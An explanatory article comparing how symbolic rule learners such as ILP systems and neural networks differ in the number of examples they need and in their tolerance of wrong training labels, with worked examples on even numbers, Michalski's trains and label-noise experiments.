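# Learning from few examples and tolerating wrong labels: symbolic and neural learners compared

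## What are symbolic and neural learners, and what counts as a label error?

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples whose answers people already know. Each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or a set of test results with a diagnosis. From these examples, the program, or learner, produces a function that assigns labels to new inputs. A symbolic learner searches for an explicit rule, decision tree or program that explains the examples. A neural learner adjusts the numerical weights of a network step by step to reduce its average error on the examples.

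A common view is that symbolic learners need only a handful of examples but fail when some of the labels are wrong, while neural learners tolerate many wrong labels but need far more data. Testing that view requires some terms, most of which can be introduced with one very small task.

### Learning "even" from eleven numbers

Suppose a learner has to work out which whole numbers are even, and its examples are the numbers 0 to 10 with their correct labels. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, use this case to explain inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of symbolic learning that builds logic rules. An ILP system receives positive examples (0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10), negative examples (1, 3, 5, 7, 9) and background knowledge, meaning facts and relations that the user supplies before the system sees any example. Here the background knowledge is that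 0 is zero, that 1 comes straight after 0, that 2 comes straight after 1, and so on. The system must find rules that, together with these facts, imply every positive example and no negative one. One solution is:

```
even(X)    ← zero(X)
even(X)    ← even(Y), succ2(Y, X)
succ2(X,Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)
```

In words, zero is even, and any number two steps after an even number is even. The learner is not given the relation "two steps after" (succ2) and has to invent it. Once found, the rules work for 12 million as well as for 12. Metagol, a purely symbolic ILP system, solved this task in Evans and Grefenstette's tests.

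In the simplest neural network, every number has its own input with its own weight *w*, and the output is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w+b)), where *b* is a term that all numbers share. The output *p* is the network's probability that the number is even. The weights start at random values. Each training step takes an example, compares *p* with the label *y* (1 for even, 0 for odd), and moves the weight a small distance against the slope of the error, which here is p − y. Repeating this thousands of times over the examples is called gradient training. Larger networks learn in the same way, with many more weights between input and output.

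After enough steps this network labels all eleven numbers correctly. Its answer for 12 depends on the starting value of the weight for 12, because no example changed that weight. Writing the numbers in binary helps a great deal. A number is even exactly when its last binary digit is 0, so one strongly negative weight on that digit is enough to identify even numbers. But the numbers up to 10 need only four binary digits, so training never changes the weight for the fifth digit, which first appears at 16.

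Gary Marcus demonstrated this weakness in a well-known 1998 experiment. As *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) describes it, the task was to copy binary numbers, and the training set held only even ones. People copied odd numbers without trouble, but standard networks ordinarily failed because no training example had a 1 in the last place. The way inputs are encoded also matters. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) reports a test of whether networks could recognise words made of two identical letters when the letters were new. The networks partly succeeded with one of three letter encodings and failed completely with the other two.

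The two learners in the "even" case started with different advantages, so the result is not a clean win for rules. The ILP system had counting built in, along with limits on the form its rules could take. Evans and Grefenstette themselves raise the concern that such limits make it easy to "bake in" knowledge of the solution. The binary network received its input in a format where a single digit gives the answer. The number of examples a learner needs therefore depends on what it was given beforehand.

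### Hypothesis spaces, bias and sample complexity

A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all rules or functions it could return. For an ILP system, this is every subset of the candidate rules, so twenty candidate rules give more than a million hypotheses. For a network, it is every function that some setting of the weights can produce.

Usually, many members of that space fit the data. For example, the eleven labels fit both the rule "even" and the rule "0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and no other number". Which rule the learner chooses therefore depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the examples equally well. *Learning Logic Programs By Discovering Where Not to Search* (2022) repeats a standard view in the field that learning without any bias is futile. In ILP the bias is mostly explicit, because the user restricts how many variables or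 relations a rule may contain, and many systems prefer short programs. In a network, the bias comes from the architecture, the input encoding and the training procedure, and is harder to identify.

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the usual requirement that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the learner must return a hypothesis that is wrong on less than a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner must have at least a 99% chance of returning a hypothesis that is wrong on less than 5% of new inputs.

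Three kinds of symbolic learner matter here: decision trees, inductive logic programming (ILP) and program synthesis. A decision tree tests an input's recorded attributes one after another and gives the label at the end of the branch it follows. ILP can also use relations between things, such as "comes after" or "is a parent of", which a table of attributes captures poorly. Program synthesis looks for a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. From machine → e, learning → g and algorithm → m, it should find "return the last character". The boundaries are loose, and *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) counts ILP as a form of program synthesis. The paper illustrates the need to learn from few examples with a Microsoft Excel feature that infers a text transformation from what the user types, since nobody could ask the user for thousands of cases.

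### What can be wrong with an example

A label error is an example whose recorded answer is wrong although its input is correct, such as the number 7 marked "even". Such errors come from human slips, faulty annotation tools and corrupted files, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025). The noise rate, written η, is the share of labels that are wrong.

An input error leaves the label correct but makes the description wrong, as when two digits of a patient's blood pressure are swapped. The kind of error greatly affects how much a learner can tolerate. If an adversary can replace randomly chosen examples, both input and label, no learner can reliably get its error below ε once the replacement rate reaches ε/(1 + ε), a result Diochnos takes from Kearns and Li. For a target error of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the data. If the adversary can change only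 the labels of those examples, a learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements with the data can tolerate rates close to one half, given enough examples.

In ILP the input and the answer can also be hard to separate, because an example may be a whole structure such as a list or a picture. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) shows three small images that spell "ILP", each with a few stray pixels and some with shifted or stretched letters. A system that must reproduce its examples exactly would have to write the stray pixels into its program.

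Ambiguous input is a separate problem, because the example may contain no error. A photograph of a handwritten 2 with the label "even" is correctly labelled, but a rule learner cannot start from pixels. The picture must first be turned into a fact such as "this is a 2", and that step is uncertain. In one of Evans and Grefenstette's illustrations, an image network gives a probability of 0.8 that the digit is a 2, and 0.1 each that it is a 4 or a 5. Cropper and colleagues call raw ambiguous data a harder and more fundamental problem for ILP than wrong labels. "Noise" often refers to both wrong labels and ambiguous input, which makes many statements about noise hard to check.

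Label errors can also be random, structured or adversarial. With random errors, every label flips with the same probability η, whatever the input. This rate must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information about the true class. Structured errors follow a pattern that may depend on the true class or on the individual input. Errors depend on the class when, for example, annotators often mistake wolves for dogs but seldom the reverse. As an example of errors that depend on the input, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be misdiagnosed than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats errors that depend on the input as the more realistic model of human annotators. Adversarial errors are ones that someone chooses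 in order to do harm.

The same rate of label errors can be harmless or ruinous, depending on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose the integers from 0 to 999 are labelled by whether they are even, and a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random. The true rule, "even", disagrees with about 250 labels, while a rival rule, "leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4", disagrees with about 375, so the true rule still fits better. If the labels of the multiples of four are flipped instead, 250 labels are again wrong, but the rival rule fits the data perfectly and the true rule still disagrees with 250 labels. More data with the same systematic error would not help.

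The damage here comes from choosing *which* labels to corrupt. Diochnos calls errors "noise" when chance decides where they can occur, even if an adversary then decides whether to make them, and "poisoning" when the adversary picks the examples. If an adversary could corrupt only a random quarter of the data, only about a quarter of the multiples of four would be exposed. The other three quarters would keep their true labels, and "even" would win comfortably.

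(The literature's own names for these kinds are a trap. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses "noisy not at random" for errors that depend on the input, while Diochnos files those under "noisy at random" and keeps "not at random" for adversaries.)

### The common claim and its wordings

Evans and Grefenstette draw the sharpest contrast in the same paper, which is mainly about ∂ILP, a hybrid that learns logic rules by gradient training. They write that if the examples contain any mislabelled data, traditional ILP systems "will not be able to learn the intended rule", while a neural system "will tolerate some bad (mis-labeled) data". They also credit ILP with generalising well from a few examples, and describe large amounts of training data as the common remedy for overfitting in neural networks.

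When the journal paper appeared, Evans and Grefenstette (2018) published a popular version, *Learning explanatory rules from noisy data*, on the website of their employer, DeepMind. They wrote that symbolic systems "require less training data but struggle with noisy data", and that deep learning is robust to noise but needs a lot of data. A table in the post reduces this comparison to yes or no. In the slides of a talk on the same work, their answers to "Robust to mislabelled data?" for symbolic program synthesis vary from "Sometimes" on one slide to "Not very" on another and "No" on a third. On a further slide, it fails "catastrophically" after a single wrong label.

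Three years later Cropper and colleagues described the two approaches as having opposite strengths and weaknesses. They wrote that neural networks scale to huge datasets and are robust to both mislabelled and ambiguous data, but are very data hungry, often struggle to generalise outside the training distribution, and are uninterpretable. ILP systems often fail to scale, "sometimes fail to handle mislabelled data" and almost always fail on raw data, but they are very data efficient, often generalise well outside the training distribution, and produce programs that people can read. "Sometimes" is much weaker than the earlier wording, and Evans co-wrote that part of the review.

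The weaker wording is better. Evans and Grefenstette define standard ILP as a search for rules that imply every positive example and no negative one. A system that requires this cannot return the true rule when a label contradicts it, so the strong claim is nearly true by definition for such systems. But many ILP systems do not fit this definition. Cropper and colleagues describe the usual fallback as covering as many positive and as few negative examples as possible, and *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) states that most ILP approaches learn from noisy data, citing work from as early as 1990.

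Some recent papers still compare symbolic and neural learners loosely. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) refers to the "brittleness" of symbolic AI, though it links this to incomplete information, not wrong labels. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) are more careful about learning from few examples. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, they treat the idea that logical knowledge lets a neural model learn from less data as a research hypothesis.

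Part of the trouble is that the claim combines several questions. For a particular learner on a particular kind of task, sample complexity can be written as a function m(ε, δ, η) of the accuracy wanted, the confidence wanted and the noise rate. The number of examples the learner needs when every label is correct is m at η = 0, and the noise it tolerates is the largest η at which m is still finite. Some of the evidence that neural networks are "data hungry" concerns neither quantity. Cropper and colleagues cite networks that learn to add 10-digit numbers, manage 20 digits and fail at 100. This is a failure to extrapolate, and more 10-digit sums might not fix it.

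Tolerating wrong labels may require more examples, so we need to know how the number required, m, grows with the noise rate, η, and how much of that growth is due to the learner. Some of it is unavoidable for any learner. Suppose the hypothesis space contains only two rules, "even" and "odd". With correct labels, one example is enough to identify the right rule. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, a majority vote needs five examples to bring the chance of choosing the wrong rule below 1%. At a noise rate of 0.4, it needs about 130.

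## Why do rule learners need few examples, and why must those be correct?

A consistent learner accepts only rules that agree with every training example. Each example eliminates the rules that disagree with its label, and the learner returns one of the rules that remain. This narrows a large set of possible rules very quickly when the labels are correct. But a wrong label eliminates the true rule, and later examples cannot restore it.

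### A search through nine rules

Wahlig (2021), in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, works through a small search of this kind. The system is Popper, an ILP program that generates a candidate rule, tests it on the examples and uses any failure to discard other candidates. The task is a cut-down version of an old ILP puzzle, Michalski's trains, in which the learner must work out what makes a train eastbound. The background knowledge describes four trains:

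- Train 1 (eastbound) has one car, which is short and has two wheels and a closed roof.
- Train 2 (eastbound) has a short car with two wheels and a jagged roof, and another car with three wheels and a closed roof.
- Train 3 (westbound) has one car, which is short and has three wheels and a closed roof.
- Train 4 (westbound) has one car, which has two wheels and a circular load.

Anything that these facts leave out counts as false, so the car of train 4 is not short. The hypothesis space holds nine rules.

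| A train is eastbound if it has a car that is... | Trains that fit |
|---|---|
| 1. long | none |
| 2. long with two wheels | none |
| 3. closed-roofed | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4. short with two wheels | 1, 2 |
| 5. long with a closed roof | none |
| 6. closed-roofed, or short | 1, 2, 3 |
| 7. closed-roofed, or long with three wheels | 1, 2, 3 |
| 8. short with three wheels, or loaded with a triangle | 3 |
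| 9. long, or short with three wheels, or short with two wheels | 1, 2, 3 |

Popper starts with the shortest rule, rule 1, which is too narrow because it fits neither eastbound train. Rules 2 and 5 add conditions to rule 1, so they must be at least as narrow, and Popper discards them untested. It also discards rule 9, which includes rule 1 as one of its alternatives, because an alternative that fits no eastbound train only makes a program longer. Popper then tests rule 3, which is too broad because it fits both eastbound trains but also train 3. Rules 6 and 7 add alternatives to rule 3, so they are too broad as well. Popper tests rule 4 next and returns it because it classifies all four trains correctly. It has tested three of the nine rules.

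Two of the four examples, trains 1 and 3, would have been enough. Train 1 contradicts rules 1, 2, 5 and 8, and train 3 contradicts rules 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which leaves only rule 4. Train 4 eliminates no rules, since none of the nine makes it eastbound.

### How many examples elimination needs

Random examples are less informative than well-chosen ones, but a standard argument in learning theory gives a number of random examples that is always enough. Let H be the hypothesis space and |H| the number of hypotheses in it. The argument assumes that the labels are correct, that the true rule is in H, and that the examples come at random from the same source as the learner's later inputs.

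Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A single random example agrees with a bad rule with probability at most 1 − ε. All of *m* independent examples agree with it with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that even one of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives the bound for a consistent learner:

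m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is (13.8 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 168 examples. After that many random examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every surviving rule is right on at least 90% of new inputs, so the learner can return any of them.

The number of examples needed is small because it grows only with the logarithm of |H|, the number of candidate rules. Each example removes a share of the remaining bad rules, so a space a thousand times larger needs only 69 more examples. A space of a trillion rules needs about 306.

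Real hypothesis spaces can be so large that the bound is huge even though it grows only with the logarithm of their size. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2026), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, consider a vocabulary of just eight relations on lists and numbers, such as "head", "tail", "odd" and "even". If a rule may contain up to four literals (the single statements that make up a rule) and four variables, there are at least 3,183,545 possible rules and so at least 2^3,183,545 hypotheses. The bound is then about 22 million examples, whereas ILP systems use only a handful.

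The difference comes from the preference for short programs. A learner that tries programs in order of size never goes beyond the size of the true one, so |H| counts only programs up to that size. The bound is about 180 examples if the target is a single rule from this vocabulary, and about 320 if it is a pair of rules. Evans and Grefenstette attribute the data efficiency of ILP to this preference for a short general program over a long list of special cases, and these bounds support their explanation.

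The bound of 180 examples is much larger than the eleven numbers in the "even" task, partly because it covers the worst case, in which every bad rule is wrong on barely more than 10% of inputs. Many bad rules are wrong much more often, so fewer examples are needed to eliminate them. If every wrong rule were wrong on half of inputs, each example would eliminate about half of those left, and 25 examples would be enough for a million rules. A person can also choose examples that eliminate wrong rules faster than random ones would, as trains 1 and 3 show.

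### What one wrong label does

Suppose someone records the wrong direction for one of the four trains. If the error is in train 3, so that trains 1, 2 and 3 are all labelled eastbound, Popper rejects rule 1, tries rule 3 and returns it, because "has a car with a closed roof" now agrees with every label. This rule is wrong, although it is short and readable. If the error is in any of the other three trains, none of the nine rules fits and Popper returns nothing.

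The true rule survives an example only if the label is correct. If each label is wrong independently with probability η, the true rule survives *m* examples with probability (1 − η)^m. For the 168 examples above, that is about 18% when 1% of labels are wrong, and about 0.02% when 5% are wrong. For the true rule to have a 95% chance of surviving, the noise rate could be at most about 0.03%, or one wrong label in 3,300.

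Collecting more data makes this worse. Raising the target accuracy from 90% to 95% doubles the number of examples needed, to 336, and at a noise rate of 1% the true rule then has only a 3% chance of fitting them all. Very small training sets are safer because they may contain no errors. With eleven examples, the true rule fits them all about 90% of the time at 1% noise and 57% of the time at 5%.

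If each label is flipped at random with probability η, where η is less than one half, a rule that is wrong on a fraction *e* of inputs disagrees with the labels at a rate of η + *e*(1 − 2η), which is never below the correct rule's rate of η. So if the hypothesis space is fixed and fairly small, a few wrong labels in a large training set usually leave no rule that fits every example.

If the language lets the learner keep adding clauses, a wrong label usually makes the program too long. Wahlig gives an example with four new trains. The first two have two-wheeled cars and are eastbound. The third has a short three-wheeled car and the fourth has a three-wheeled car. Both should be westbound, but the third is mislabelled "eastbound". With correct labels, the shortest solution would be "has a two-wheeled car", which takes three literals. With the error, the learner has to add a second clause,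 "or has a short three-wheeled car", and the program grows to seven literals. It then misclassifies every westbound train with a short three-wheeled car. At the extreme, the program has one clause for each positive example, which amounts to memorising them and is useless for any train not in the training set.

Mislabeling an eastbound train as westbound can do more damage than the reverse, because an extra clause can only make more trains eastbound. Suppose that in the same example the third train has its correct label, but someone marks the first train, whose two-wheeled car is long, as westbound. The learner then has to give up the rule "has a two-wheeled car", and the shortest rule that fits is "has a car with a closed roof".

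Popper's pruning can also discard the true rule before Popper tests it. In another of Wahlig's examples, the true rule is "has a short car with two wheels", and one train marked eastbound by mistake has only a long car. Popper tests "has a short car", which fits every eastbound train except the mislabelled one. Because of that one miss, Popper treats the rule as too narrow and discards everything narrower, including the true rule. Pruning saves a lot of work when the labels are right, but one wrong label can make it remove a large part of the search space. Wahlig goes on to build a version that scores rules and accepts some disagreement.

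### What the vocabulary contributes

The bound assumes that the true rule is in H. In ILP, the person who supplies the background knowledge and templates is largely responsible for ensuring this while keeping H small enough to search. In their survey *Turning 30*, Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020) attribute ILP systems' ability to generalise from few examples, often only one, to the strong bias that background knowledge imposes. They also call the choice of background knowledge crucial, and note that experts have traditionally written it by hand, which can be difficult and expensive.

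If the user describes the cars in the train task but leaves out the number of wheels, trains 1 and 3 have the same description, a single short car with a closed roof. One is eastbound and the other westbound, so no rule can separate them. Every label is correct, but the learner cannot tell whether a label is wrong or the description is incomplete.

Templates can also exclude the right rule. If the user allows only one condition on each car, the learner can no longer consider "short with two wheels". "Short" alone also fits train 3, and "two wheels" alone also fits train 4, so again no rule agrees with all the labels. Metagol, the ILP system that solved the "even" task, relies on templates called metarules. One of them, the chain rule, has the form P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B), and Metagol fills in P, Q and R with relations from its vocabulary. Filling in "tail" for both Q and R gives a program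 that drops the first two elements of a list. According to Wahlig, the main drawback of this approach is that it needs a user who can write suitable metarules. The *Turning 30* survey found little research on which metarules a given task needs.

Some rule languages can express the right answer but require far more examples to learn it. In the earlier task of returning the last letter of a word, two clauses are enough if a rule may refer to itself (recursion): the last letter of a one-letter word is that letter, and the last letter of a longer word is the last letter of what remains after removing the first. These clauses work for words of any length. Without recursion, the learner needs a separate clause, and so an example, for each length. It will fail on any word longer than those it has seen.

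According to the survey, too much irrelevant background knowledge also harms learning. The system Metagol_DF has this problem because it stores every program it learns for use in later tasks. A successor, Forgetgol, deletes some of them, and in experiments with many tasks this reduced both the size of the hypothesis space and the number of examples needed.

Most of the extra rules that a rich vocabulary allows increase learning time but not the number of examples needed. Cropper and colleagues, who counted the 3,183,545 rules above, wrote a program that finds pointless rules using only the background knowledge. Some of these rules can never apply, such as one that requires a number to be both odd and even. Others are redundant, such as one that requires a number to be both odd and an integer. Ten seconds of this preprocessing cut the learning time for one task from over ten hours to two seconds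 without changing predictive accuracy. A rule that never applies, or that gives the same answers as a shorter one, doesn't add a separate candidate for the examples to eliminate.

### A trillion programs with 4,104 meanings

A template that generates N clauses allows 2^N programs, one for each choice of which clauses to include. Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, worked out how many of these programs differ in what they imply and so count as separate competitors.

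One of their cases uses a record of marriages between fifteen families in Renaissance Florence. The background knowledge lists the twenty marriage ties and marks one family, the Medici, at the start. Each tie gives two clauses, one for each direction, of the form "if this family is marked, so is that one". A program is any subset of these 40 clauses, so there are 2^40 programs, about 1.1 trillion. A program's meaning is the set of families that end up marked, and all these programs have only 4,104 distinct meanings.

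Most differences between programs have no effect. A clause that starts from a family the mark never reaches does nothing, and if two routes lead to the same family, either is enough. The Medici have six ties, so six clauses lead out from them. If those six are off, the other 34 can be on or off in any combination, and all 2^34 of these programs, about 17 billion, mark only the Medici.

The bound should count distinct meanings rather than programs, because two programs with the same meaning give the same answer to every question, so any example rules out both or neither. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 again, the formula gives about 307 examples for 2^40 programs but about 113 for 4,104 distinct meanings. The learner is the same in both cases and never needed 307 examples. That figure was larger only because it counted equivalent programs separately. Using fewer examples also reduces exposure to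 errors. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, the true rule has a 32% chance of agreeing with all 113 examples and a 5% chance of agreeing with all 307.

Learning theory has long measured a hypothesis space by its number of distinct functions, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge. Their contribution is to find this number for templates with recursion, where it can't be read off the list of clauses. The number of distinct functions is not always so much smaller than the number of programs. For a tree of 366 carnivore concepts taken from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, 2^365 programs have about 10^91 meanings, and the bound on the number of examples needed falls only from about 2,560 to about 2,120. A tree has one route to each concept, so fewer programs have the same meaning.

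The drop from a trillion to 4,104 does not reflect a very strong inductive bias. The Medici are always marked, which leaves fourteen other families and 2^14, or 16,384, possible sets of answers. The template allows a quarter of these, so knowing the labels of some families helps little in predicting the rest. Given a random 80% of the labels, a learner that treats all meanings as equally likely predicted the others with an average penalty of 0.79, on a scale where a coin toss scores 1.

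A preference that suits the target makes far more difference. In the carnivore task, the researchers compared that even-handed learner with one that treats all *programs* as equally likely, and so favours meanings that many programs share. Both saw 20% of the labels. When the researchers produced the target by switching clauses on at random, the program-counting learner's penalty was 0.21 and the even-handed learner's was 1.28, which is worse than tossing a coin. When they picked the target evenly from all meanings, the even-handed learner did better, with a penalty of 0.86 against 1.00. Learning from few examples depended on having the right preference, and these two preferences differed only in whether the learner counted programs or meanings.

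The same paper directly tests elimination with wrong labels. The researchers asked a learner about random families or concepts, showed it the label after each answer, and flipped each label with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20%. The learner deleted every meaning that disagreed with a label, and in every run, at all three noise rates, it ended with no meanings left. This test is harsher than an ordinary ILP training set, because the Florentine runs had 300 questions about fourteen families. Each family came up about 21 times, and once a family has received both labels, no meaning can agree with them. The learner also does nothing but eliminate meanings, unlike a working ILP system. Once it had no meanings left, it answered "marked" to everything and was wrong about 43–47% of the true labels in the last quarter of the runs. With no flipped labels, it made about five mistakes in each Florentine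 run and none in the last quarter.

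## Why do neural networks tolerate wrong labels, and what does that cost in data?

One wrong label makes a learner that works by elimination permanently discard the true rule. In a neural network, the same label moves the weights slightly in the wrong direction, and other examples can move them back. This averaging accounts for most of a network's tolerance, but it requires many other examples and fails if their errors all push the weights the same way.

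### How averaging cancels random errors

In practice, each training step uses a batch of examples, often about 128. The step averages the slopes of the examples' errors, where each slope is p − y as in the "even" task, and moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Suppose a network has to tell dogs (y = 1) from cats (y = 0), and each label flips with probability η. At the start of training the network gives every photo a probability of about 0.5. A correctly labelled dog then has a slope of −0.5, which pushes *p* up, and a mislabelled dog has a slope of +0.5, which pushes it down. The average slope over many dogs is

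(1 − η)(−0.5) + η(0.5) = −0.5 × (1 − 2η).

The same holds for cats, with the directions reversed. Random flips therefore multiply the expected push by 1 − 2η, where η is the fraction of wrong labels. This factor is 0.8 when 10% of labels are wrong and 0.2 when 40% are wrong. The expected push still points the right way as long as η is below one half.

Any single example can be misleading, but averaging over a batch works like the majority vote between "even" and "odd". At a noise rate of 40%, that vote needed about 130 labels to be right 99% of the time.

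Training also settles on the right answers, because the average slope reaches zero at p = 1 − η for dogs and at p = η for cats. At a noise rate of 40%, a network that has learned only the general pattern gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.6 for dogs and 0.4 for cats. It is less confident than it should be, but it gives the same answers as a network trained on clean labels. With more than two classes, the right label can be in the minority as long as it is more common than any single wrong label.

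In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) conclude from earlier theory that random label errors leave the best possible classifier unchanged. A model can therefore tolerate almost any rate of them, provided it is flexible enough and has enough examples. Simple models, typically linear ones, can end up no better than guessing even when random errors are fairly rare.

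### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known test of this tolerance in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept every training image once with its correct label and, for each one, added α more examples with labels drawn at random from all the classes. They then tested the trained networks on correctly labeled images.

A random label is sometimes right by chance, so α overstates the ratio of wrong labels to right ones. With ten classes and α = 100, an average of 11 labels in every 101 are correct and 10 go to each wrong class, which makes the noise rate about 89%.

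| Images | Classes | α | Share of labels that are right | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 100 | 11% | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photos) | 10 | 10 | 18% | over 85% |
| ImageNet (larger photos) | 1,000 | 5 | 17% | over 70%, counting any answer in the top five |

The MNIST result is the most surprising of the three, because the right label was only 1.1 times as common as any particular wrong one. On ImageNet it was about 200 times as common, because the random labels were spread over a thousand classes. MNIST is therefore the hardest test of averaging, although its images are much the easiest to classify.

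Accuracy also depended on the type of network. At α = 100 on MNIST, a network with no hidden layers reached 40%, while a four-layer convolutional network, which looks for local patterns across the image, reached 91%. Larger networks generally lost less accuracy as the noise increased.

Rolnick and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on giving the random labels to repeated copies of the same images. With copies, one picture of a 7 might carry all ten labels, and no network could fit them all. Real datasets usually have one label per image, which a network can memorize, so using copies could have made networks look more tolerant of wrong labels than they would be in practice. On a subset of MNIST with 2,500 correct labels, the results were essentially the same whether the random labels went to copies or to new images.

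They also tested whether errors cancel within a batch. Under heavy noise, accuracy improved as the batch grew from 32 to 256 examples. To imitate an infinitely large batch, they replaced the random labels with the exact mixture of labels that each image would receive on average. Accuracy then did not fall as α rose, so the damage in ordinary training came from the random scatter of labels around their average, which a larger batch reduces. Lower learning rates, meaning smaller steps, also worked better at high noise, because many small steps average over more examples than a few large ones.

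### The price in examples

The MNIST network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty. The full training set, including random labels, grew from about 22,000 examples to 510,000, so a fivefold increase in the ratio of random to correct labels required about 23 times as much data.

This is close to what averaging predicts. The right label exceeds each of the others by a share 1/(1 + α) of all labels, and random scatter in these shares shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. The number of examples needed should therefore grow with (1 + α)², which is about 21 times larger at α = 50 than at α = 10. Beyond the threshold, extra data added little accuracy.

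The design also keeps the number of correct labels fixed as wrong ones are added. In most real datasets the total is fixed, so every wrong label replaces a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels did more harm than gaining wrong ones, and that clean labels always worked better for the same quantity of data. The "massive label noise" in their title describes what networks can tolerate when examples are plentiful, which they are not for a hospital with 2,000 labelled scans.

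### Networks can also memorise every label

Averaging does not fully protect a network from wrong labels, because a network can also learn labels that follow no shared pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and leaving the training settings unchanged. A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing gives. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels. Networks also fitted the labels when the images were made of random pixels.

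This is memorisation, in which the network fits individual examples, including wrongly labelled ones, without learning a general rule. Memorisation does not require an unusually large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on *n* examples with *d* input values each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as their network had.

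The same kind of network can learn digits from labels that are 89% wrong and can also memorize completely random labels. It can do both because it learns the shared pattern first and fits the wrong labels later. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave early evidence for this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones and found that accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it fitted the rest. The boundaries between classes also became more intricate as the network went from learning real patterns to fitting errors. The researchers measured this intricacy by how often an unnoticeably small change to an image would change the network's answer.

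A small calculation shows why this order occurs. Suppose a network is trained on 100 dog photos, 40 of them labelled "cat". It has one weight that responds to all dogs, and one private weight for each photo that responds only to something peculiar to that photo, such as a patterned carpet.

- **At the start**, every photo has p = 0.5. The shared weight gets 60 pushes of 0.5 in the right direction and 40 in the wrong one, a net push of 10. Each private weight gets a push of 0.5. The shared weight therefore moves twenty times as fast, and the network soon calls all 100 photos dogs, including the 40 that say "cat".
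- **Later**, the pushes on the shared weight balance at p = 0.6, because 60 × 0.4 = 40 × 0.6. The private weights have nothing to balance them. Each mislabelled photo still pushes its own weight by 0.6, and over a long training run these weights grow until every photo gets the answer on its label.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves that a linear model whose inputs have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples learns mainly from the correct labels at first but eventually memorises every wrong one. As the model fits the correct labels, their slopes shrink towards zero and the slopes of the wrong labels come to dominate. The paper reports the same pattern in a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled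 images and later switched to the wrong labels. In a similar experiment, *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021) found that the network learned until about epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), stayed at its peak until about epoch 40, and then memorised the wrong labels.

### What memorisation does to accuracy

In the dog example, memorisation would do no harm, because a new photo has none of the private features. Only the shared weight affects its answer, and that weight still favours "dog". Researchers call this kind of fit "benign". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats benign fitting as the central puzzle of these networks, which can fit clean data perfectly and still do well on new inputs.

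Fitting wrong labels usually hurts a network's accuracy on new examples, because the features it uses to fit them are rarely unique to one example. If it fits a wrong label by relying on the carpet in a photo, it may misclassify a new photo with a similar carpet. When Zhang and colleagues randomized part of the CIFAR-10 labels, their networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of guessing. Below that level, the networks were still learning the pattern left in the labels.

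*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, introduced earlier, includes a set of about 90,000 training images of tissue in nine classes. The researchers corrupted the labels either at random or according to the input, in which case they used a second network to find the wrong class that each image most resembled. The table gives the accuracy of a network trained without any protection against label errors.

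| Errors in the training labels | Best epoch | Epoch chosen with a noisy validation set | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94% | 91% | 84% |
| 50%, random | 94% | 93% | 52% |
| 20%, following the input | 93% | 93% | 86% |
| 50%, following the input | 77% | 76% | 57% |

When 50% of the training labels are randomly wrong, stopping training in time gives accuracy 42 percentage points higher than training to the end. The final accuracy of 52% is about what a learner would get by copying the label of the most similar training image, since half of those labels are wrong.

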